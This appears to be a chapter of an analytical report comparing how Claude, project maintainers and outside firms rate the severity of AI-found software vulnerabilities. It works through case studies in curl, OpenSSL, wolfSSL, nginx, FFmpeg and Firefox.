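Up to four parties may rate the same finding. Claude rates it first, and Anthropic records that rating before any outside review. Claude has read the code closely but may lack information about which features people turn on or which attacks the project tries to stop. If the finding goes to an outside firm, the firm adds its own rating.

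The maintainer's rating usually comes from the project's advisory. Maintainers know their default settings and what they have promised their users, but they may know little about the programs others build on theirs. A CVE authority may also publish a CVSS score, and that authority is sometimes the company that found the flaw.

Code can be wrong without being insecure, so whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends partly on what the project promises. *Not a Security Issue* (2026), a post about projects' security policies, notes that AI scanners constantly flag code that doesn't do what its documentation describes. A function that raises an error when it should return an empty value has a bug, but if the documentation promises that a function makes HTML from strangers harmless and it doesn't, that is a vulnerability, because other programmers rely on it for protection. The post also says that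 Django, a toolkit for building websites, asks people who report flaws to leave out CVSS scores and severity assessments.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for the disagreements in its November dashboard. It says Claude can't see a project's own severity rules when it rates a flaw, so "what one maintainer rates as critical another may rate as low". Part of this problem looks fixable. *Not a Security Issue* collected around 500 repositories that include a threat model, a document describing the attacks a project does and doesn't defend against. A language model could read that document before choosing a rating. But many projects have never written their rules down, and only their maintainers can supply them.

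### 91.5 per cent against 51.3 per cent

In September 2026 Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' for all the ledger findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

Garrity didn't give the number of findings. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 117. Claude would then have rated 107 of them critical or high, and the maintainers 60. This is plausible, since the ledger then listed 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub advisories, and some flaws had both. If 117 is right, the maintainers rated at least 47 of the 107 findings Claude rated critical or high (44 per cent) as medium or low.

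That gap is too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample, but the sample is not typical of Claude's findings. Maintainers can rate only the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, and Anthropic prioritizes those that already look critical or high in severity. This selection makes the original rater seem more prone to exaggeration than they are.

Some of the 40-point gap between Claude and the maintainers probably arose because the maintainers were rating flaws that Claude had already called serious. Suppose that 50 of 100 flaws are serious, and that Ana and Ben each judge four flaws in five correctly. Ana will call about 50 flaws serious, and 40 of them will be. If Ben then rates only those 50, he will call about 34 of them (68 per cent) serious, although he and Ana are equally good and neither exaggerates. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, because nobody has asked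 maintainers to rate a random sample of Claude's findings.

The ledger also gives each rating as a single word, without the answers to the CVSS questions that produced it. In June Garrity pointed out that readers therefore can't tell why Claude's ratings are higher, and that the raters may not have used the same method. The answers could show, for example, whether Claude tends to assume that an attacker can take full control where a maintainer expects only a crash. Garrity suspected that Claude was making a generic judgement, without a prompt from someone who knows how to rate severity.

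The November dashboard allows a rough check on the maintainers' figure. Of the 95 public CVE records it lists, 52 (55 per cent) are labelled critical or high, close to Garrity's 51.3 per cent. Each label seems to be the maintainer's where there is one, but some must be Claude's own, because not every maintainer has rated the flaw.

Severity labels differ sharply between projects. All 12 records for the office suite LibreOffice are rated medium, and the seven for Wireshark are rated medium or low. All 12 for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP are rated high or critical. Yet most of the flaws in all three are memory-safety bugs.

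Ratings may differ between projects because developers make different assumptions about damage. The same memory error can be rated high if they assume an attacker could gain full control, but medium if they assume only a crash. LibreOffice's developers may usually assume something closer to a crash, which would explain their ratings. Whatever the reason, the overall percentage depends a good deal on which projects have published their advisories.

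### The outside firms' ratings

The firms that Anthropic engaged disagreed with Claude much less than the maintainers did. The November dashboard compares their ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
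| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88 per cent of cases. The firms kept Claude's "critical" rating for only 170 of 302 findings, but they lowered most of the others one step, to high. The combined totals for critical and high were therefore close, at 1,430 for Claude and 1,411 for the firms.

Anthropic writes that the firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms take each project's rules into account. But if that were enough for the firms to know as much as the maintainers, we would expect the two groups' totals to be more similar.

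The table probably overstates the agreement, because it covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. When a firm lowers a flaw to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so the flaw may never enter the table. The May figures covered all the findings that Claude had rated critical or high and the firms had checked. Of those they judged to be real, the firms rated 69 per cent critical or high, compared with 96 per cent (1,373 of 1,430) in the November table. Claude may have improved between May and November, but the May figure is a better guide to how often experts agree with its high ratings.

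Anthropic had earlier cited 89 per cent agreement across 198 reviews, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called that evidence incomplete. The dashboard doesn't show whether the firms see Claude's rating before they choose their own. If they do, that could also bring the two ratings closer together.

### Disputed ratings in OpenSSL, wolfSSL and nginx

The ledger lists CVE-2026-45447, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, as critical. It is a use-after-free in code that checks signatures on messages such as signed emails. If a message leaves a certain list empty, OpenSSL frees memory that belongs to the calling program. The program usually crashes when it later frees the same memory, but in some programs an attacker might be able to run their own code.

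*ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* (2026), the flaw's page in Anthropic's ledger, lists the maintainer's rating as critical, but OpenSSL (2026) rated the flaw High in its own advisory. Claude and Calif, the outside firm that reviewed the flaw, also rated it high. The ledger's label may come from the GitHub advisory that it links to, or it may be a clerical error. The ledger also dates the report to 28 May, a month later than OpenSSL does. The difference in ratings wouldn't affect Garrity's comparison, which counts high and critical together.

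Other flaws in the same advisory show how much weight OpenSSL gives to whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code. One overflow can write several gigabytes past the end of a one-byte buffer, but OpenSSL rated it Low because none of its network or certificate code can trigger it. A program would have to call the vulnerable function directly or register a custom string type, and then pass in about half a gigabyte of an attacker's data. Another flaw lets an attacker crash a program, but OpenSSL rated it Low too because it only affects programs that have turned on two settings that are off by default.

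OpenSSL gave a Moderate rating to a flaw reported by Alex Gaynor of Anthropic. The flaw can expose messages encrypted in a mode called AES-OCB and let an attacker forge new ones, which is about as bad as an encryption flaw can be for the programs it affects. But it affects only programs that use AES-OCB through a function that OpenSSL's documentation recommends against.

Optional features also explain several disagreements over wolfSSL, another encryption library. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw in which the library reuses a number that it should use only once with each key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0JRYQPCF · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describe overflows that also need particular settings. Claude rated all three high, and wolfSSL rated them medium:

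| Flaw | Condition | Claude | Firm | wolfSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5446 | Someone has compiled in the ARIA cipher | High | High | Medium |
| CVE-2026-5447 | Someone has turned on a certificate option when compiling | High | Medium | Medium |
| CVE-2026-5503 | A client encrypts its opening message but has no server name set | High | High | Medium |
| CVE-2026-5479 | A program decrypts ChaCha20-Poly1305 data through a compatibility layer | High | High | High |
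| CVE-2026-5477 | A message is longer than 4 GiB | High | High | High |

The ledger doesn't give wolfSSL's reasons, so the conditions are only a likely explanation. They can't be the whole explanation, because wolfSSL also gave a high rating to a flaw that needs a message of more than 4 GiB. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZZY4987K · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) reports that an attacker could forge the code that proves such a message is genuine. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) reports that the library decrypts a message without checking whether anyone has tampered with it. Both flaws defeat a check that programmers use the library to perform, and wolfSSL may consider that serious even when the conditions are rare.

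CVE-2026-27654, a flaw in the web server nginx, affects only servers that include an optional file-management module and use it with a particular pair of settings. Calif wrote that few servers are exposed, but that the flaw is severe for those that are. OSV's *CVE-2026-27654* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 8.8, in the high band. The score's entry for special attack requirements is "none" because the analyst must assume that those settings are already in place.

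Anthropic's *ANT-2026-HY56VRSB · nginx* (2026) shows that Claude also rated the flaw high. That rating is right for the exposed servers, but the owner of an ordinary nginx server can ignore the flaw. Calif handled the report, but the ledger has no rating from a firm or a maintainer, so Garrity's comparison could not have included the flaw.

### FFmpeg and a video game from 1995

A disagreement about one of Google's findings became public in late 2025. Google's Big Sleep had found a use-after-free in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, an old game animation format. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reported that the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. Niedermayer (2025) credited Big Sleep in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, a set of patches that included a fix dated 21 August.

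FFmpeg's developers called the finding "CVE slop". In October they questioned whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to search other people's "hobby code" with AI and leave the repairs to volunteers. Volunteers write nearly all of FFmpeg, while Google and many other companies use it in their products. Google's disclosure policy added to the pressure. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the company announces that it has found one, and it starts a 90-day countdown to publishing the details whether or not anyone has written a fix. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* described a wider worry that AI tools were producing more and more reports, most of them low priority.

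Google also had defenders, including the software-security executive Dan Lorenc, who argued for reporting such flaws. The obscurity of the game is a weaker argument than it seems. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), which contains Google's description, FFmpeg can trigger the flaw just by checking whether a file is in this format. An attacker therefore needs a program that includes the decoder and will examine a file they send, not a person who plays Rebel Assault II. Nobody appears to have shown that the flaw is exploitable, but Google was right to treat it as a possible vulnerability.

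FFmpeg's better argument is that Google should send a fix with each report, because it has the money and engineers to do so, and fixing a bug in a format that hardly anyone uses is a poor use of a volunteer's time. Severity ratings make this worse if they are too high, because a volunteer who sees "high" may put off more useful work. Google wasn't consistent about this bug's severity. TechSpot reported that it was a "medium-impact" bug, but Google's CVE record scores it 8.7, which is high.

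### When a low rating is the mistake

Maintainers can also rate a vulnerability too low, especially when their software is a component of other people's products. OpenSSL's Low rating for the multi-gigabyte overflow is reasonable for OpenSSL itself. But the overflow would be serious for a company whose program passes enormous files from strangers straight to the faulty function, and OpenSSL's developers have no way of knowing whether such a program exists.

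SQLite's developers described CVE-2025-6965 much more mildly than Google did. If the exploited Android flaw from 2026 was the same one, their description greatly understated the danger to phones.

Even when a project fixes a flaw quickly, others may go on distributing the old code. *CVE-2025-59734*, a page on the website of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, shows that Ubuntu's developers decided not to fix the FFmpeg flaw in six releases because the changes were "too intrusive". FFmpeg's quick fix made little difference to any of those releases that contained the flaw, though some may never have, as Google's record lists only FFmpeg versions from 7.1.1 onwards as affected.

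Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* states that the company generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity, with some exceptions. That makes sense for the official rating, since maintainers usually know more about the software. Companies that build on the software still need to judge how severe the flaw is in their own products.

### How well do other raters agree?

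It would be unfair to expect Claude to match the maintainers perfectly if experienced organisations can't agree with each other. They disagreed about the FFmpeg flaw to a striking degree. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) gives a draft score for it alongside almost the same description as Google's:

| | Google | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) | 6.5 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
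| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Loss of availability | None | High |

Red Hat and Google gave opposite answers about all three kinds of damage. They used different versions of CVSS, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But replacing Red Hat's answers about the damage with Google's raises the version 3.1 score from 6.5 to 8.1. Red Hat labelled the flaw "Important", the second-highest grade on its own scale, despite the medium score.

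Red Hat's entry wrongly expands SANM, the name of the animation format, as "Scaleable Adaptive Network Management", which may have influenced its score. The entry places the attacker on the same network segment as the victim, although a malicious animation could come from anywhere. Google also specified that the attacker must be on a nearby network, without explaining why.

Some disagreements come from reasonable differences in judgment about a flaw's impact. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* explains why the company scored a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 6.8 when NIST had given it 6.1. The flaw lets another user of the same computer read one of Claude's replies. Red Hat rated the loss of confidentiality as high because a reply might contain passwords or keys, while NIST rated it as low. Neither rating is plainly wrong, because what a reply contains depends on what people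 ask Claude to do.

Scores for the ksmbd flaw that Heelan found with o3 ranged even more widely, from 4.7 to 8.8. These individual cases stand out because the raters disagreed, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. Mell and colleagues didn't measure this either, because they tested the CVSS equation and not whether different people answer the CVSS questions the same way.

Still, ordinary inconsistency should push ratings up about as often as down. In the November table, the firms rated 169 findings lower than Claude had and only 56 higher. Claude therefore seems to have a tendency to overrate flaws, though the gap of 40 percentage points probably exaggerates it. A fairer test would compare the firms' ratings with the maintainers' for the same findings, to see how much of the gap remains when people do the rating. The ledger contains both ratings for at least some findings, but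 Anthropic's table compares the firms only with Claude.

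## What happened when one project, curl, was scanned by many AI tools?

Ratings are easier to compare within a single project, where the same few people judge every report. The best-documented example is curl, a tool and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He has written publicly about reports from at least five AI systems and how his team judged them.

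### From junk reports to useful ones

In 2025 curl's developers received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. The developers had to read each of these reports to find out that it was worthless. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. According to AISLE, it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries in seven years.

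During the same period, a few people got much better results using AI tools from AISLE and ZeroPath, and later OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg estimated in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026) that these three tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs, roughly one in 20, were vulnerabilities with CVE records. AISLE counts 24 code changes and five CVE records of its own from the months before the bounty closed. Its researcher Stanislav Fort argued that mass use of AI had made the typical report worse and the best reports better. AISLE has an interest in saying so, but the fixes that curl accepted support him.

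The typical report improved in March, as Stenberg (2026) described in *High-Quality Chaos*. People were sending reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all used AI, but made-up flaws had nearly disappeared. The team confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of the reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the junk reports began. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, or about one new vulnerability a week at that confirmation rate.

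Better models and tools are more likely to be the main reason for the change than the closing of the bounty, though closing it may have discouraged some junk reports. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend, and they had not all just closed a bounty.

### One flaw from Mythos

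Anthropic offered some open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Stenberg accepted but never received access. Instead, someone who already had access to the model scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May. The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

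The model's report on curl listed five vulnerabilities that only the model had confirmed. After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one of them and rated its severity low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed about 20 bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were very well explained and found barely any false positives.

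He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools had. He still considers AI tools in general far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers, but he added that the vulnerabilities they had reported in curl so far were all new instances of familiar mistakes.

His verdict on Mythos rests on a single scan by one person. Copies of the model read different files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the code. In Anthropic's own searches, the model could also run the program to test for suspected flaws, and it took about a thousand such searches to find the OpenBSD flaw. The curl scan is therefore weak evidence of the most the model could do, though it gives a reasonable idea of what a maintainer could expect from one report.

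### Eighteen flaws in June

On 24 June curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, a record for the project. The release post rates four medium and 14 low. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026), AISLE found six of the 18, including the oldest, CVE-2026-8932, which dates from March 2001.

That flaw can arise when a program connects to a server that identifies each client by a digital certificate. To save time, curl keeps connections open and reuses them. Suppose an accounting program uses the curl library to contact a bank, first with one company's certificate and then with another's. The library could send the second company's request over the connection it had opened for the first, and the bank would treat it as coming from the first company. The command-line tool is not affected. curl rated the flaw low, presumably because few programs change certificates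 between requests to the same server.

Nothing crashes when this happens, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect it however long it ran. That explains why the flaw lasted 25 years better than neglect does, although someone reading the code with this mistake in mind could have found it. The mistake is also a familiar one in curl. FuzzingBrain had reported that curl could reuse a connection under the wrong login, and five of the 27 vulnerabilities that curl published in June and September involve wrongly reused connections. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a set of flaws, researchers give them to their models and search for similar ones.

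Outsiders rated at least one of the June flaws far higher than curl did. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 9.8 (critical) for a use-after-free that curl rated low. To trigger it, a program must set up a rarely needed feature of HTTP/2 (a version of the protocol that carries web pages), reset the transfer and then close it. The program's author, not the attacker, decides whether that happens, so curl's rating seems much more accurate. curl removed the feature in the same release. Stenberg's team doesn't publish CVSS scores, because it cannot know how other people's programs use the library.

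### The first high-severity flaw since 2023

In late May, Stenberg wrote that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one, CVE-2026-92392. Tong had used OSS Scanner, a scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects three weeks later. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Before this flaw, curl had published only two high-severity ones since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

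The flaw is a use-after-free that a malicious server can trigger when someone uploads data to it over HTTP/2. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the server could run its own code on the uploader's machine, and that Tong's report included a complete, reproducible demonstration. Very few of the other findings from AI tools have been shown to be exploitable.

The attack needs a lot of luck, though. The victim has to choose to upload something to the attacker's server, and the upload has to be around 135 kilobytes. The attacker also has to know what type of processor the victim's copy of curl runs on. Memory has to be arranged in a particular way, which varies by Linux version and by program. Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely cause a crash, so his team chose "high" over "critical". He expected half his readers to call the rating too high and the other half too low, but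 he wrote in his weekly email of 16 October that hardly anyone commented.

### Forty-five reports from OSS Scanner

Because Anthropic had found that flaw, Stenberg thought it would be useful for curl to join OSS Scanner, he wrote in his email of 14 November. On 5 November curl received its first batch, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 as medium and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave his team's verdicts on the 45 two weeks later:

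| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report claimed that correct code was unsafe and proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91 per cent) described a real problem in the code, though only one in nine described a vulnerability. The 91 per cent is close to the 94.2 per cent true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts ordinary bugs as real.

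Stenberg pointed out that 11 per cent is below the average for reports to curl in 2026. With only 45 reports, that difference could easily be chance, because two more confirmed vulnerabilities would have brought the batch up to the 15 to 16 per cent he gave in April. Ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of this batch but about 43 per cent of other reports earlier in the year, a gap far too large to be chance. Many more of those other reports, perhaps two in five, must have described no fault at all. OSS Scanner therefore wasted less of the team's time on imaginary faults, but Stenberg said it was "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

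The severity ratings here were modest, and the mistake was treating the bugs as security problems at all. In Anthropic's ledger, by contrast, Claude rated most findings critical or high, and maintainers often disagreed.

#### A higher bar for "low"

curl had also become stricter. The team had always had a few issues that it privately called "lower than LOW", which it fixed without requesting a CVE number. Stenberg's post *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes one. Under certain conditions, curl would accept the wrong certificate for a web address that began with a dot, such as ".example.com". The internet's normal naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attacker would need to arrange for the victim's machine to recognise one. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which helps to run the CVE Program, and in June MITRE agreed with curl that it was not a vulnerability.

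By October the team was applying this reasoning more widely. Stenberg complained that AI tools kept finding strange combinations of options that no real program would use. Each CVE record also makes work for security teams around the world, who have to check and update their copies of curl. So some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier, and the 11 per cent is not directly comparable with older figures.

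The curl team may be biased toward a strict definition of a vulnerability, because its members are exhausted by vulnerability reports and a stricter definition makes their work easier. They stopped accepting reports for all of July to rest. But since late October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so anyone can read the 45 reports and dispute the team's decisions. The team also intends to fix the ordinary bugs, so the classification matters less to users.

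Some of the criticism of OSS Scanner relied on unfinished figures. On 9 November, before curl had finished assessing the batch of 45 reports, VulnCheck wrote that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, or 56 per cent, as vulnerabilities. The team eventually accepted only five of the 45, so at least ten of the other 15 must have been undecided at the time or changed later. The final rejection rate of 89 per cent looks worse for Anthropic, but 36 of the 40 rejected reports had identified real bugs.

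Fixing those bugs took a lot of work. Many reports included a proposed patch, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg called the findings "trivial" and said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later batches were similar. A second batch of 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, and Anthropic rated them all low. Stenberg wrote in an email on 5 December that the team had put off looking at them until after its next release.

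### Were the later tools searching cleaner code?

Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos's predecessors had an advantage in his comparison, because they had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Suppose three equally good tools scan a program with 100 bugs, one after another, and each finds half of the bugs that remain. If the developers fix the bugs from each scan before the next, the first tool finds 50, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13. The totals would make the first tool seem four times as good as the third. Real bugs also vary in difficulty, which makes the comparison even less fair to the third tool, because it is left with the bugs the others found hardest.

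By May, AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had led to hundreds of fixes in curl, so Mythos would probably have found more if it had gone first. But this can't fully explain why it found only one vulnerability, because curl's table of CVE records lists at least 20 others, published in June and September, that were present in the version released a week before the Mythos scan. Four of those 20 are use-after-frees, yet the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Two are in the HTTP/2 code, which the Mythos report listed among the areas covered. Mythos may have listed some of the 20 as ordinary bugs, but probably not the use-after-frees, unless it badly misclassified them.

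The earlier tools had also missed most of these flaws, at least in their earlier scans. It makes more sense to think of each scan as finding some of the remaining bugs than as finding all of them. AISLE kept looking, and its total rose from five CVE records to 35, more than any other group or person, according to Stenberg's blog. Most of the increase came after the Mythos scan. AISLE probably owes much of its lead to this continued searching, so the totals do not show that its system is better than Mythos in a single run.

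If the scans had been using up curl's supply of vulnerabilities, the number in each release should have begun to fall. It hasn't done so clearly:

| When curl published them | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | 18 |
| 24 June | 18 |
| 2 September | 9 |
| 14 October | 24 |
| Due on 9 December | 19 |

The September figure is low partly because of the July break. The first row follows from Stenberg's email of 18 September, in which he wrote that curl had published 45 so far that year. The December release would bring the 2026 total to 88, compared with about 170 in the project's entire history before then.

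The numbers could stay high even as the code gets cleaner, because more people are searching, their tools keep improving, and developers add new flaws as they change the code. Two of the June vulnerabilities first appeared in version 8.18.0, which was then about half a year old. None of the eight reports in the week before Stenberg's email of 21 November turned out to be a vulnerability. This may be a sign of a slowdown, but at a 15 per cent confirmation rate it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

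The September find is more impressive because other tools had already scanned curl. If the code behind the high-severity flaw was there during those scans, OSS Scanner found the worst flaw in three years after all the other tools had missed it. That would count against Stenberg's judgement in May that Anthropic's technology was no real advance, although by September Anthropic may have been using a stronger model as well as a different method. It would also show why counting findings is a poor way to compare tools, since the single flaw in the September report mattered more than all 45 in the November batch together.

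### What kind of flaws were left?

By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had paid for in seven years. This total is slightly lower than the release figures imply, probably because the team published some flaws in early 2026 that it had confirmed before the year began. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that only 14 of the 81 (17 per cent) were memory-safety mistakes.

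Most of the other 67 were logic flaws. In the June and September releases, for example, curl could send a password to the wrong server, skip a check on a server's identity or accept a cookie it should have refused. The curl results are therefore much better evidence on logic flaws than Anthropic's published examples from February and April. People using AI tools found dozens of such flaws in a program that others had fuzzed for years, and some were very old. Stenberg suggests one reason is that the tools can use knowledge of the protocols curl implements to detect code or comments that contradict them.

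However, few of these flaws were dangerous. The curl project rated five of the 27 published in June and September as medium severity and the other 22 as low. SecurityWeek reported in June that nobody was publicly known to have used any curl flaw in a real attack.

### Can curl stand for other projects?

curl is one of the most thoroughly tested programs written in C. Before the AI tools arrived, its developers had used continuous fuzzing, several static analysers and paid audits, and they had written or rewritten each line about four times on average. We should expect AI tools to find fewer serious flaws there than in most software. Most widely used C and C++ projects are not even enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. Stenberg himself warned that any project that had not yet used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws.

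AISLE's results in other projects are consistent with this. In August the company announced six high- and critical-severity flaws in FFmpeg, one scored 9.8. The curl project rated none of AISLE's many finds in its code as high severity, and Anthropic reported the project's only high-severity flaw of the year. Some of the contrast may come from the ratings, because AISLE was describing its own work on FFmpeg and curl's standards are stricter than CVSS.

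In other ways, curl may make AI tools look worse than they would elsewhere. Its library has 308 settings for transfers and its command-line tool has 274 options, so a model has more chances than it would with a simpler program to report problems in combinations that nobody uses. The share of findings that count as vulnerabilities also depends on the project's rules. The Linux kernel team, which has a much looser policy on CVE numbers, might have accepted most of the 41 real problems in the OSS Scanner batch as vulnerabilities.

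Few projects could have checked the batch as well as curl, which has a full-time lead developer, an experienced security team and enough volunteers to assess 45 reports in under two weeks. A project with one part-time maintainer might have left the reports unread, or accepted Anthropic's labels and published 45 vulnerabilities. It might also have applied the patch that would have made its software less safe.

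## How serious were the finds in browsers, kernels and cryptography?

A flaw in a web browser, an operating system's kernel or the cryptography that both rely on is usually more useful to attackers than a typical flaw in curl. Browsers run code from every website a person visits, and anyone who controls the kernel controls the machine. A break in a widely used cryptographic algorithm could expose people's messages even if they had installed every update. Firefox offers the clearest evidence on severity, because its maker, Mozilla, has published its own ratings and the number of bugs behind some of its CVE records.

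### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks

In its work with Mozilla, Anthropic first tested whether Claude could reproduce old Firefox flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced many, but its training data might have included descriptions of them. So Anthropic had it search the current version of Firefox for unreported flaws.

After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. One researcher confirmed it, followed by two others. By the time they sent Mozilla the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first.

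The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports. In two weeks Claude found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. About one report in five described a vulnerability, slightly more than the 15 to 16 per cent that curl's developers confirmed in spring. Mozilla had agreed to accept crashes that might have nothing to do with security, so the other reports weren't necessarily mistakes.

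Anthropic described the 14 as almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70. It also wrote that the 22 were more than anyone had reported in any month of that year. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, and Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives an average of 21.5.

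The two companies probably counted different things. Mozilla often puts many bugs under one CVE number, so Anthropic may have counted CVE records while Mozilla counted bugs. The 22 are about 9 per cent of the roughly 258 bugs that Mozilla fixed in 2025, which is still a lot for two weeks' work by people from outside the project.

Mozilla fixed most of the flaws in Firefox 148, which Mozilla (2026) announced on 24 February. Its own engineers then searched for more and found dozens, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

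### 271 bugs, three CVE numbers

In April, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the company had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The official advisory credited only three CVE records to people using Claude, one rated high and two moderate. SecurityWeek, in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, took this as a sign that many of the 271 were probably minor, or too minor for a CVE record.

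That guess was reasonable but wrong. Mozilla later explained that 180 of the 271 bugs were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The three credited records covered bugs that Anthropic had reported a couple of months earlier, which weren't among the 271. Mozilla had put the bugs it found itself into three "rollup" records, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

Mozilla's Firefox 150 advisory (2026) has 43 entries covering about 356 bugs. Of these, 316 are in rollups, which are entries that group many bugs together. That is 45 more than the 271 Claude found, because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla's staff found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. The rollup entries list Mozilla's engineers and fuzzing team as the reporters and don't mention Claude or Anthropic. A search of CVE records for "Anthropic", like the one VulnCheck ran in April, would therefore miss the largest batch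 of Firefox bugs that Claude had found.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, nearly 20 times its monthly average for 2025. They came from these sources:

| How people found the bugs | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models, used by Mozilla | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods, used by Mozilla | about 37 |
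| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI models therefore found at least four fifths of the bugs Mozilla fixed that month. Older methods such as fuzzing still found about 37, more than Mozilla used to fix in a typical month from all sources. But the models found several times as many, in a program that Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed heavily for years.

Mozilla has continued to use rollups, which group multiple bugs under one CVE record. Mozilla (2026) lists one for Firefox 152, and Mozilla (2026) lists another for Firefox 154 under the broader title "Internally found bugs". Both are rated high, but their descriptions don't give the number of bugs, so counting CVE records could greatly understate the number of flaws.

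### What Mozilla's "high" rating means

Mozilla's severity ratings are better evidence than Claude's, because Mozilla maintains the browser. Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A bug that also needs unusual and complicated steps from the victim is moderate, and one that causes only a harmless crash is low. A bug that would otherwise be high is critical if it is already public or attackers are known to be using it.

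Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit before deciding how to treat a bug. If a sanitizer reports a use-after-free or an access outside the permitted memory, the developers assume that somebody could exploit the bug with enough effort. They would rather spend their time fixing it than arguing about it. This is sensible, but it means that the 180 high-severity bugs rank as "fixed" on the ladder of evidence, and few people outside Mozilla can tell how many would have reached "shown exploitable".

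The rule also helps explain why about two thirds of the bugs were rated high severity in both Anthropic's February search (14 of 22) and Mozilla's April batch (180 of 271). Mozilla built its AI system on top of its fuzzing tools and asked the model to find a bug and write a test case that demonstrates it. A test case that triggers a sanitizer meets most of the requirements for a high rating.

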